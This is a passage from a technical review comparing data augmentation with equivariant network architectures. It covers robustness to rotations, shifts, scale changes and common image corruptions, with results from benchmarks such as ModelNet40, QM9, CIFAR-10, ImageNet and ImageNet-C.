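For $\lambda = 1$, the ordinary model's weights are both 1/3, so it predicts $\tfrac{2}{3}a$, with a mean squared error of $1/9 \approx 0.11$. A constrained model cannot use $b$, and augmentation with upside-down copies drives $w_b$ to zero. Both then have $w_a = 1/2$ and an error of 0.25. The ordinary model has a lower error because two small weights incur less penalty than one large weight that gives the same prediction. Test-time averaging has the highest error, 0.44, because it cancels the contribution of $b$ to the ordinary model's prediction, leaving $\tfrac{1}{3}a$.

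If the crystals arrive upside down, the ordinary model's two terms cancel. It predicts zero for every crystal, and its error rises from 0.11 to 1. The invariant model's error stays at 0.25.

Lawrence and colleagues analyse the case where the penalty is almost zero. They prove that, with more examples than features, augmentation reduces the expected error however uneven the data are, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others. The toy task's formulas for the excess error of the two fits still hold. However, the error of test-time averaging can grow without limit as the correlation between invariant and other features becomes stronger.

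Augmentation can do harm when there are more features than examples, which is closer to the situation of a large neural network. Lawrence and colleagues simulated 100 examples with 500 features, where the space of invariant functions has 200 dimensions. The data vary strongly in only 50 directions, each an equal mixture of an invariant and a non-invariant feature, and weakly in all the others. As the weak variation shrinks to zero, the ordinary and augmented fits both recover the right function on average, but the augmented fit is more sensitive to noise. Putting these sizes into the paper's formulas gives an excess error of 1.25 times the noise variance for the ordinary fit and 2 times for the augmented one.

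Both fits have enough weights to reproduce the noise in the training labels exactly. The ordinary fit can spread that noise over 450 weak directions, where it barely affects predictions. Augmentation leaves only 150 of these directions, so the noise affects predictions more.

Augmentation can also do harm without correlation. Even with perfectly balanced data, the augmented fit's error grows very large when the number of invariant features is close to the number of examples, though augmentation helps when there are only a few such features. The theory therefore shows that harm is possible, but only experiments can show whether it happens in a particular neural network.

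### Where augmentation and equivariance still helped

Lawrence and colleagues trained networks with and without random rotations, as well as equivariant networks of similar size. The table gives accuracy for the digits and objects, and average error for the molecules. "Ordinary" means without augmentation. The equivariant results apply to both poses, since rotation doesn't affect the networks' accuracy.

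| Task | Ordinary, stored pose | Augmented, stored pose | Equivariant | Ordinary, rotated | Augmented, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 40.7% | 97.6% |
| ModelNet40 objects | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% | 16.9% | 62.4% |
| QM9 dipole size (debye) | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.131 | 0.471 | 0.243 |
| QM9 energy gap (eV) | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.151 | 0.278 | 0.171 |
| QM9 heat capacity (cal/mol K) | 0.143 | 0.146 | 0.110 | 0.210 | 0.147 |
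| QM7b dipole vector (atomic units) | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.053 |

On ModelNet40, augmentation lowered accuracy in the stored pose by 16 percentage points. The equivariant network did slightly worse still and took about 16 hours to train instead of 8. The size of the loss depends heavily on the network, however, and a larger transformer with 4.7 million parameters lost only 8 points, falling from 84.5% to 76.8%. The equivariant network's 60% is also well below the best results for such models. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) reports about 84–86% on ModelNet40 for its equivariant model, and higher figures for some specialised designs. Lawrence and colleagues were comparing training methods rather than trying to set records.

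Both molecular datasets are also strongly unbalanced, yet augmentation, surprisingly, nearly halved the error on QM7b dipole vectors, even for test molecules in the stored pose. Equivariance reduced it further. The QM9 results are more mixed than they appear in the three rows above. On four measures of total energy, the equivariant network's average error was about twice the ordinary network's, but the three runs of each network varied so much that the difference may be due to chance.

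A strong imbalance therefore doesn't predict harm by itself. A second measure tests whether orientation helps to predict the label. A small, untrained equivariant network assigns an orientation to each input, and another network predicts the label from that orientation alone. Lawrence and colleagues then repeat this with randomly rotated inputs and compare the results. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5% with the stored poses and 8.9% with random ones, a ratio of 1.4. The ratios for the original molecular tasks were between 1.02 and 1.05, so orientation contained almost no useful information.

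They also made orientation carry a great deal of information by turning every QM7b molecule so that its dipole pointed along the same axis. The ratio rose to 3.5. The ordinary network's error on dipole vectors fell from 0.100 to 0.037, slightly below the equivariant network's 0.041.

This measure can explain why enforcing a symmetry did harm on ModelNet40, but not why it helped on molecules that were already aligned. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that it helped because small groups of atoms, such as a carbon and its neighbours, recur at many angles across molecules, even if each whole molecule has a standard pose. When they applied the imbalance test to single atoms with their bonded neighbours, accuracy fell from about 98% to 66%. An equivariant network can recognise such a group at any angle, and augmentation encourages an ordinary network to do the same.

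The idea is plausible, but local balance can't be sufficient. Patches of ten neighbouring points from ModelNet40 objects scored only 56%, so they are even more balanced than the pieces of molecules. Augmentation still reduced accuracy on ModelNet40.

### When the standard pose disappears

On ModelNet40, the ordinary network is the best choice when test objects keep the standard pose. Under rotation, its accuracy falls from 78% to 17%, while the augmented network stays at 62%. A developer who tested only on held-out data in the standard pose would see a 16-point advantage for the ordinary network and miss that it is 45 points worse on rotated objects. Given these accuracies, augmentation is more accurate overall once about a quarter of the objects are randomly rotated. For the larger transformer, a tenth is enough.

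PointNet and DGCNN, two standard networks for 3D shapes, fail in the same way. *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* reports that both lose more than 50 points of accuracy on ModelNet40 when they are trained only on rotations about the vertical axis and tested on arbitrary rotations.

Suitable training can remove most of this weakness. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) compares 20 models on ten categories of ModelNet40 objects with various corruptions. On the rotated objects, a rotation-invariant architecture achieved the best result, 90.0%, while the best standard network trained with an extra loss that encourages invariance reached 88.5%. Training may not need to cover every transformation. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, a transformer trained on a narrow range of transformations of QM9 molecules remained approximately invariant on a separate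 range. Wang's networks did not extrapolate like this, so relying on it would be unwise.

Lawrence and colleagues recommend an equivariant method whenever the model has to work in new orientations. If it doesn't, they advise caution only where the data are unbalanced and the imbalance helps to predict the labels. They have not found how predictive the imbalance must be before equivariance does harm.

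It is also possible to keep the symmetry and still use the pose. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, give the model the object's pose $R$ as a second input and require that

$$f(gx,\, gR) = f(x, R).$$

The output stays the same if the object $x$ and its recorded pose $R$ rotate together, but the model can still learn, for example, that a part near the top of an upright chair is probably its back. In experiments, such a reference frame consistently improved results, including on aligned ShapeNet objects. However, the pose must be known. If an object is tilted but recorded as upright, $x$ has rotated and $R$ has not, so the output is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

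Lawrence and colleagues also tried selective augmentation, using the classifier from the imbalance test to choose, for each digit, only the quarter turns that seemed reasonably likely to occur in the original data. They tested this on 1,000 digits in three versions, with none, all or only the 3s, 4s and 5s rotated. In each version, selective augmentation did nearly as well as full augmentation or no augmentation, whichever was better. But the method leaves out orientations that are missing from the training data, so it offers no protection if they appear in use.

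## Images that are moved, rotated or rescaled

People tend to centre what they photograph, so objects in photographs have a usual position as well as a usual orientation. An object near the edge is therefore a distribution shift for a classifier trained on centred objects. Convolutional networks, the standard tool of computer vision for about a decade, have some built-in protection against this shift.

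A convolution slides one small set of weights, called a filter, over the whole image, as Le Cun and colleagues' digit reader did. For a greyscale image $x$ and a filter $\kappa$ of 3 × 3 weights, the output at position $p$ is

$$(\kappa \star x)(p) = \sum_{u} \kappa(u)\, x(p+u),$$

where $u$ runs over the nine offsets within one pixel of the centre. Because the weights $\kappa(u)$ do not depend on $p$, moving the image by $t$ moves the output map by $t$ as well, which makes the layer translation equivariant.

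### Why the symmetry is only approximate

This argument assumes that the image has no edges and that the network keeps every position. In practice, networks shrink their feature maps. Some layers compute an output only at every second position (a stride of 2), and others use pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its maximum or average.

Taking the maximum of each pair of pixels in the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 0, 1, 1, 0. If the row moves one place to the right, both 1s fall into the same pair and the result is 0, 0, 1, 0, which is not a shifted copy of the first. This is aliasing, in which coarse sampling turns fine detail into a pattern that depends on where the samples fall. Blurring the feature map before shrinking it reduces the problem. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) explain in *Alias-Free ViT* that the nonlinear steps between layers also cause aliasing, which matters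 for shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

Borders cause a different problem, because part of the filter lies outside the image near an edge and networks usually fill the gap with zeros. The same object then produces different values at the edge than in the middle, and later layers carry the difference inwards. When a real camera moves, part of the scene also leaves the frame and something new enters, which no architecture can undo.

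### Sharing weights across rotations

Ordinary convolution does nothing for rotated images. A group convolution extends the weight sharing to them. For quarter turns, the first layer applies each filter in four orientations and produces a set of four maps. If the image makes a quarter turn, each map turns with it and the four maps swap places in a cycle. Filters in later layers have a weight for every combination of offset and orientation, and they turn and cycle in the same way. Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images*, give the general form for a group $G$:

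$$(\kappa\star f)(g) = \int_G \kappa(g'^{-1}g)\,f(g')\,dg'.$$

Here $g'^{-1}g$ is the transformation that leads from $g'$ to $g$, so it corresponds to the offset $u$ in an ordinary convolution. For a finite group, the integral is a sum. A classifier can make its answer invariant by averaging over all positions and orientations at the end.

An ordinary 3 × 3 layer with 64 input maps and 64 output maps needs 9 × 64 × 64 weights and uses each of them once at every position. A four-rotation layer with 64 input and 64 output maps groups each into 16 sets of four. It learns one filter per output set, which takes 9 × 64 × 16 weights, but it applies each filter in four orientations, so it uses each weight four times at every position.

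| Layer | Maps | Weights | Multiplications per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| Four rotations, equal maps | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| Four rotations, equal weights | 128 | 36,864 | 147,456 |

So the constraint saves three quarters of the weights for the same arithmetic, or quadruples the arithmetic for the same number of weights.

A change of coordinates can also reduce the arithmetic. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ swap when the image is mirrored. An equivariant linear layer must turn them into $pa+qb$ and $qa+pb$, which takes four multiplications. If the network stores $a+b$ and $a-b$ instead, the layer needs only two, multiplying the first by $p+q$ and the second by $p-q$. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) applies this idea to three families of image networks and roughly halves both their weights and their arithmetic. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025),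 in *Quick ViTs*, extend it to the group of eight quarter turns and reflections. Their linear layers have an eighth as many weights as usual and need 5.33 times fewer multiplications.

### Shifted images, with and without augmentation

Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, asked how far augmentation can replace the convolutional structure. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes. Gunasekar placed every training image in the centre of a 48-pixel canvas filled with the average colour. This left room to shift the test images by up to 8 pixels in each direction without losing any content.

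The convolutional networks were versions of ResNet-18, including an antialiased one that blurs its feature maps before shrinking them. Gunasekar compared them with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they should influence one another, and with a multilayer perceptron, made of fully connected layers. All the models trained for 1,600 passes through the data under each of four regimes. Basic augmentation flips images and shifts them by up to 4 pixels. Advanced augmentation adds a random mix of other alterations, erases patches and blends pairs of images. A further version leaves out the shifts and shears. The table gives accuracy on centred test images.

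| Augmentation | ResNet-18 | Antialiased ResNet-18 | Transformer | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.6% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| Basic | 96.1% | 95.6% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Advanced, no translations | 96.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Advanced | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

Without augmentation, a shift of two pixels in total could lower ResNet-18's accuracy by more than 5%, and in the worst position its accuracy fell to 81.8%. Batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages recorded during training, seems partly responsible. The accuracy of a version with a different normalisation fell only from 91.5% to 88.0%. The transformer and the perceptron lost accuracy sharply after one or two pixels, and their largest losses were 30–50%.

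Basic augmentation almost eliminated the problem for convolutional networks. The one with the different normalisation scored between 95.6% and 96.0% at every position on the canvas. The other two architectures also became more robust, but they started from a lower accuracy. With advanced augmentation, every architecture handled large shifts, and the perceptron became less accurate than the others only when the horizontal and vertical shifts added up to 10–12 pixels.

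Augmentation without translations raised the transformer's accuracy on centred images from 77.6% to 95.1% but did little for its robustness to shifts. The convolutional networks did become robust to shifts on CIFAR-10, though not consistently on other data.

The networks were trained on shifts of at most 4 pixels but were robust to shifts of up to 8. For convolutional networks, training on one-pixel shifts was nearly enough. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of larger images, they stayed accurate at shifts of 16 pixels in each direction. The transformer was robust up to a total shift of about 20 pixels and the perceptron up to about 14, compared with at most 8 in training. Wang's networks, by contrast, failed on rotations outside their training range. Convolutional networks may generalise to larger shifts because a stride of $s$ breaks translation symmetry only for shifts that are not multiples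 of $s$, so training on small shifts would cover most of what the network still has to learn.

### Which augmentations help on ImageNet

Translations also help convolutional networks on ordinary photographs. ImageNet is a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and its usual augmentation cuts out a region of random size and position and resizes it. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) tested the changes in position and size separately. ResNet-18 reached 63.5% accuracy without augmentation and 70.1% with the usual method. Random translations alone, of up to 30% of the image's width and height, raised accuracy to 69.1%, which accounts for 86% of the gain from the usual method. Varying only the size of a central crop gave 67.8%. The test images were unaltered, so these are gains in ordinary accuracy.

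The distribution of crop sizes mattered as well as the range. When Bouchacourt and colleagues kept the same range but heavily favoured small crops, accuracy dropped to 63.7%, erasing nearly all the benefit. Small crops make objects look larger in training than in testing, an example of the mismatch that Bouyahia and colleagues describe.

Bouchacourt and colleagues also measured how far a transformation moves an image's internal representation, relative to the distance between two random images. By this measure, a trained vision transformer was slightly more translation invariant than a trained ResNet-18. This can happen because convolution provides equivariance, and an untrained ResNet-18 was equivariant to translation but not invariant. Training made the models less invariant to rotation, which makes sense if most photographs are upright. Bouchacourt and colleagues concluded that the data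 influenced invariance more than the architecture or the augmentation did.

### Segmentation on a sphere

Augmentation was less successful when Gerken and colleagues tested it on spherical images. They projected handwritten digits onto a sphere and compared networks equivariant to all rotations of the sphere with ordinary convolutional networks that used a flat map of it. In the main comparison, the equivariant networks trained only on unrotated digits, while the ordinary ones trained on randomly rotated copies.

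On classification, augmentation eventually brought an ordinary network to about the same accuracy as an equivariant one. The ordinary network, with 5 million parameters, reached 97.49% after 26 hours of training, while the equivariant network, with 150,000 parameters, reached 97.64% after 15 hours.

On segmentation, which labels every pixel, the ordinary networks did not catch up with the equivariant one. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the digit classes. An equivariant network with 204,000 parameters scored 78.28% with 60,000 training images. Ordinary networks with 218,000, 1 million and 5.5 million parameters all levelled off well below that. The 5.5-million-parameter network did no better than the 1-million-parameter one, and scores improved little between 240,000 and 1.2 million training images. Enlarging the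 equivariant network to 820,000 parameters didn't help either; it scored 76.71%. The equivariant network kept its lead when each sphere had four digits and when items of clothing replaced the digits.

Segmentation is harder than classification because the correct output changes with the orientation. A classifier should give a 7 the same label at every angle, so it can discard the angle, but a segmentation network must also place every part of the digit correctly. An augmented network has to learn from examples how the output changes with orientation, while an equivariant network that can segment a digit in one orientation can segment it in all of them.

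In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) measured how well spatial information survives inside networks when an image is slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early layers of a ResNet-18 classifier scored about 0.95. The deepest layers scored about 0.45 without augmentation and 0.62 with it. Segmentation networks can recover some of the lost information. In a U-Net, a common segmentation design, extra connections copy detailed early maps directly to later layers, and the score recovers there.

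Gerken and colleagues' result doesn't show that augmentation must fail at segmentation, because a flat map badly distorts shapes near the poles and the ordinary networks weren't designed to handle this. Gerken and colleagues suggest testing non-equivariant networks adapted to the sphere. Their equivariant network also took 111 milliseconds to process an image, compared with 6 for an ordinary network of similar size.

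### Brain tumours at different scales

Equivariance to scale is harder to build into a network than equivariance to quarter turns, because there are infinitely many sizes and shrinking a digital image destroys detail. *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data* (Wimmer, Golkov and colleagues, 2023) uses a U-Net whose filters come in four sizes, from 100% down to about 73%. The network is equivariant only to these steps, and only approximately, because resizing introduces small errors.

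The task was to mark tumours in three-dimensional brain scans, using up to 250 scans for training. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is perfect. The best scale-equivariant network, trained without augmentation, scored 0.882 ± 0.104 on scans of the original size. An ordinary U-Net, trained on scans randomly shrunk to between 70% and 100%, scored 0.846 ± 0.128. The gap is small compared with the spreads, and only a scan-by-scan comparison would show how consistent it is.

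When both kinds of network trained with augmentation, the scores were as follows.

| Size of test scans | Scale-equivariant | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.876 | 0.846 |
| 90% | 0.875 | 0.854 |
| 80% | 0.877 | 0.848 |
| 70% | 0.868 | 0.840 |

The augmented U-Net was already almost insensitive to scale. The equivariant network was better by 0.02–0.03 at every size, including the original, so its advantage seems to come from learning more from the same scans. This would also explain why its lead was much larger with only 10 or 15 training scans, where it performed up to three times as well. Augmentation still helped the equivariant network on shrunken scans, perhaps because it supplied the sizes between the four steps.

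### Current vision models

Most of these experiments used small networks, but vision transformers now dominate. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) describes DINOv3, a family of vision transformers from Meta with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion images. Training on so much data might make special designs unnecessary.

The evidence from its predecessor, DINOv2, is mixed. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could segment images using DINOv2's features. The overlap score was 0.762 for upright images and 0.760 for images shifted sideways with wrap-around at the edge, but it fell to 0.476 for images turned upside down and 0.456 after a quarter turn. Even when average accuracy holds up under shifts, individual predictions can change. *Lost in Translation* (2024) used a nearest-neighbour test and found that DINOv2 gave the same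 answer after a one-pixel shift less than 85% of the time, and less than 63% of the time when an adversary could choose the shift.

Sensitivity to rotation is sometimes useful. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* points out that captions may mention orientation, so preserving information about orientation can help models trained to match images with captions.

Architectural constraints still work at a larger scale, but with very different drawbacks. The table compares two designs with their ordinary counterparts on ImageNet. "Altered" means the worst of many small whole-pixel shifts in the first two rows and random rotation in the others.

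| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy, altered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 70.9% | 69 hours of training |
| Alias-free XCiT-Small | 81.8% | 81.3% | 487 hours of training |
| ViT-H | 84.6% | 72.0% | 168 billion operations per image |
| Rotation-invariant ViT-H | 84.7% | 84.7% | 104 billion operations per image |
| Hybrid ViT-H | 85.0% | 71.6% | 102 billion operations per image |

Michaeli and Soudry removed the sources of aliasing from a transformer and replaced its attention, the step that combines information from different patches, with a shift-equivariant version. This added no parameters but made training take seven times as long, mainly because the extra filtering runs slowly on current hardware. The model's equivariance is still slightly inexact, and its near-perfect consistency applies to images that wrap around at the edges. It was also more robust to realistic camera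 shifts than the other transformers they tested.

Nordström and colleagues made the first half of their transformer equivariant and then made its features invariant. This model uses about 40% fewer operations than the original but processes only 15% more images per second. Its guarantee covers only quarter turns and reflections. The hybrid version drops the constraint halfway through, which makes it slightly more accurate on upright photographs but removes the protection against rotation. None of these models trained on rotated images, so the comparison doesn't show how well augmentation would have worked.

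Vision-language models can describe rotated photographs well but have more trouble comparing unfamiliar shapes. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 was right on 99.5% of photographs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92.7%. They scored 92.3% and 86.5% on sketches, and 75.6% and 76.9% on handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Newer models may well do better.

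Qiu and colleagues attribute the decline to a reliance on recognising what an image depicts, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. The characters were rotated by 10° to 90° and the photographs by multiples of 90°, so the two tests differ in more than content. GPT-5.2 also scored only 74.3% on printed English letters, which must be among the most familiar shapes in its training data.

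## Images degraded by noise, blur and weather

Noise, blur and fog destroy some of a photograph's content, so they don't form a symmetry group as rotations do. An architecture could still make a predictor completely insensitive to them, but the predictor would then be useless.

If a classifier's answer never changes when noise alters each pixel by at most 5 units on the usual scale from 0 to 255, it must give every image the same label, because 51 such steps can turn any image into any other. Exact insensitivity to blur is slightly less restrictive. A predictor whose scores vary smoothly with the pixels and never change under blurring can use only an image's average colour, because repeated blurring turns the image into a flat patch of that colour.

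A few corruptions, such as a uniform change in brightness, are closer to symmetries. Adding a constant to every pixel can be undone by subtracting it, so a network that first subtracts the image's average brightness gives exactly the same output with or without the change. This no longer holds exactly when pixels reach the maximum brightness a stored image allows, because the differences between those pixels are lost. For corruptions in general, a realistic aim is to keep the predictor accurate under moderate damage, and only tests can show whether it is.

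### The ImageNet-C benchmark

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It consists of the ImageNet validation images with 15 types of corruption, each applied at five severities.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
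| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Every network is tested on the same corruptions, whereas an attacker tailors worst-case perturbations to a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and provide four others for use during development.

Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error divides the network's total error by that of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the mean corruption error (mCE) averages the result over all 15 types:

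$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

Dividing a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100; lower scores are better.

ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many of these studies use, scored 76.7. Most of its improvement over AlexNet came from better accuracy on all images, since its error on clean images was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score, which subtracts the clean error first. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this measure, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

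### How AugMix works

Augmentation is the most common response to corruptions, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still calls it a dominant direction. Training on the test corruptions would defeat the purpose of the benchmark, so *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) used simple operations such as rotation and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. It excluded noise, blur and any operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, such as contrast or brightness changes.

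AugMix treats each training image $x$ as follows:

1. Make three altered copies. Each goes through its own chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, with random strengths where the operation allows it.
2. Draw three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to 1, and average the three copies pixel by pixel with these weights.
3. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original:

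$$x_{\mathrm{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x).$$

4. Repeat the first three steps to produce a second mixture.
5. Run the network on the original and both mixtures, and penalise disagreement between the three predictions.

Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Mixing several short chains with the original produces variety without moving as far from it.

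The network's predictions are lists of class probabilities, $p_0$ for the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the mixtures. With $M$ as their average, the loss is

$$\ell(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_j\,\|\,M),$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero only if all three predictions agree. Only the original image is compared with the label. The mixtures affect training through the consistency penalty, which does explicitly what the second term of the augmented loss did in the least-squares example.

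The table shows results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 23.9% | 80.6 |
| Random chains, no mixing or consistency loss | 23.6% | 76.1 |
| AutoAugment, a learned choice of operations | 22.8% | 72.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet, photographs repainted in other styles | 27.2% | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 |
| AugMix with Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9 |

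AugMix improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Adding stylised images reduced the mCE further but lowered clean accuracy. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) also found trade-offs between robustness and clean accuracy with a different augmentation method, and likewise stressed the importance of mixing.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix with and without its main components on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Standard training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains of augmentations reduced it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing several chains without the loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the variety of the training images.

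Hendrycks and colleagues describe the extra computation as limited, and AugMix adds none when the network is in use. But training takes considerably more computation, because the loss needs three predictions per image instead of one. The ImageNet runs also made 180 passes through the data. If standard training made 90, as is common for ResNet-50, AugMix needed about six times as much network computation. Preparing the mixtures adds an average of 12 image operations per training image.

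### When training on one corruption helps with another

AugMix helped with noise and blur without training on either, which is surprising given an earlier experiment. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 everyday categories, where guessing gives about 6% accuracy. Networks trained on one distortion outperformed people on that distortion. But a network trained on either salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, or uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, had an accuracy close to guessing on the other.

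Training on more distortions barely improved accuracy on unfamiliar noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on all eight but reached only 11–14% accuracy on the omitted noise, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. The uniform-noise images were also grey and low in contrast, but the networks had trained on each of those changes separately.

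*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offers an explanation that fits both results: augmentation helps with corruptions whose effect on the image is similar to its own, even if the operations differ. Overlaying shifted copies of a photograph, as AugMix does, looks much like motion blur. Solarising, which inverts bright pixels, can resemble impulse noise.

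To measure this similarity, they used the last hidden layer $\phi$ of a network trained without the augmentations under study. They described each transformation $t$ by its average effect on that layer, and measured how close an augmentation method ever comes to a corruption:

$$v(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\phi(t(x)) - \phi(x)\bigr], \qquad d = \min_{a}\,\bigl\lVert v(a) - \mathbb{E}_c\,v(c)\bigr\rVert .$$

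The minimum runs over 100,000 transformations $a$ sampled from the augmentation method, and the average runs over random versions $c$ of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues took the minimum because a few training examples similar to the corruption are enough to reduce error on it. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

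Across 512 combinations of nine basic operations on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least like those in ImageNet-C. They chose the severities so that a model with standard training had about the same error on both sets. The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50.

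| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian, noise in random squares | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian each did about 9 points better than standard training. On the new corruptions, AugMix's advantage fell to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1.1. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts images by altering their internal representation in another network, gave a larger advantage on the new corruptions, but this was still almost half lower than on ImageNet-C.

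These averages also depend on which corruptions are included. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been at most 0.2 points better than standard training. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes the same criticism of corruption benchmarks in general.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, and found no such pattern. Error rose by at most 1.1 points, and for a small vision transformer it fell from 44.5% to 41.1%. This suggests that gains from better networks or larger training sets may carry over more reliably, although the five networks differed in too many ways to separate these causes.

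### Changes to the architecture

Anti-aliasing is a small architectural change that blurs feature maps before the network shrinks them. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) shows how to add it to existing layers. For max-pooling, the modified layer takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result with a small fixed filter and then keeps every second position.

Anti-aliasing raised ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by 0.7–0.9 percentage points. It also made predictions up to 2.1 points more consistent when the image moved, whereas doubling the number of layers added only 0.6 points. But *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that on images unlike the training data, moving the image by one pixel could still change an anti-aliased network's prediction up to 20% of the time.

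The blur filters add no weights to learn and little arithmetic of their own. But a convolution that previously computed every second position in each direction must now compute every position, which quadruples the arithmetic in that layer. Zhang therefore left the first such layer of ResNet-50, where the maps are largest, unchanged.

On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 73.4 for an anti-aliased ResNet-50, compared with 80.6 for standard training. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of anti-aliasing, because they trained the standard network themselves but downloaded the anti-aliased one. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50, which has the same clean error as the standard network, scored 76.7, which would reduce the improvement from about 7 points to about 3. Compared with that network, the anti-aliased one is 6–8 points better on pixelation, JPEG compression and the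 three kinds of noise, and at most 3 points better on any other corruption. This makes sense, since the blurring used in anti-aliasing mainly suppresses fine detail.

Other architectural changes helped as much or more. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained all the networks below on clean images only.

| Network | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| Multigrid, which processes several scales at once | 24.6% | 73.3 |
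| DenseNet-121, with connections between many layers | 25.6% | 73.4 |
| ResNeXt-50, with parallel branches in each layer | 22.9% | 68.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, a larger version | 21.0% | 62.2 |

Without any special augmentation, ResNeXt-50 matched the score of ResNet-50 trained with AugMix. These designs are better networks in general, and making them larger helped further, but none of them guarantees anything about performance on corrupted images.

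Restricting a network to small patches can guarantee that local damage changes its output only slightly, but this does not help with noise, blur or fog, which affect every patch. Suppose the network scores every 33 × 33 patch of a 224 × 224 image separately, from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. Damage confined to a 10 × 10 square touches at most 1,764 of the 36,864 patches, so it cannot change the average by more than 0.05, whatever it looks like. A patch-limited network also cannot use the overall shape of an object, which often survives when fine texture does not. The multigrid network combines fine detail with a wider view at every layer, and it was better than ResNet-50 on noise.

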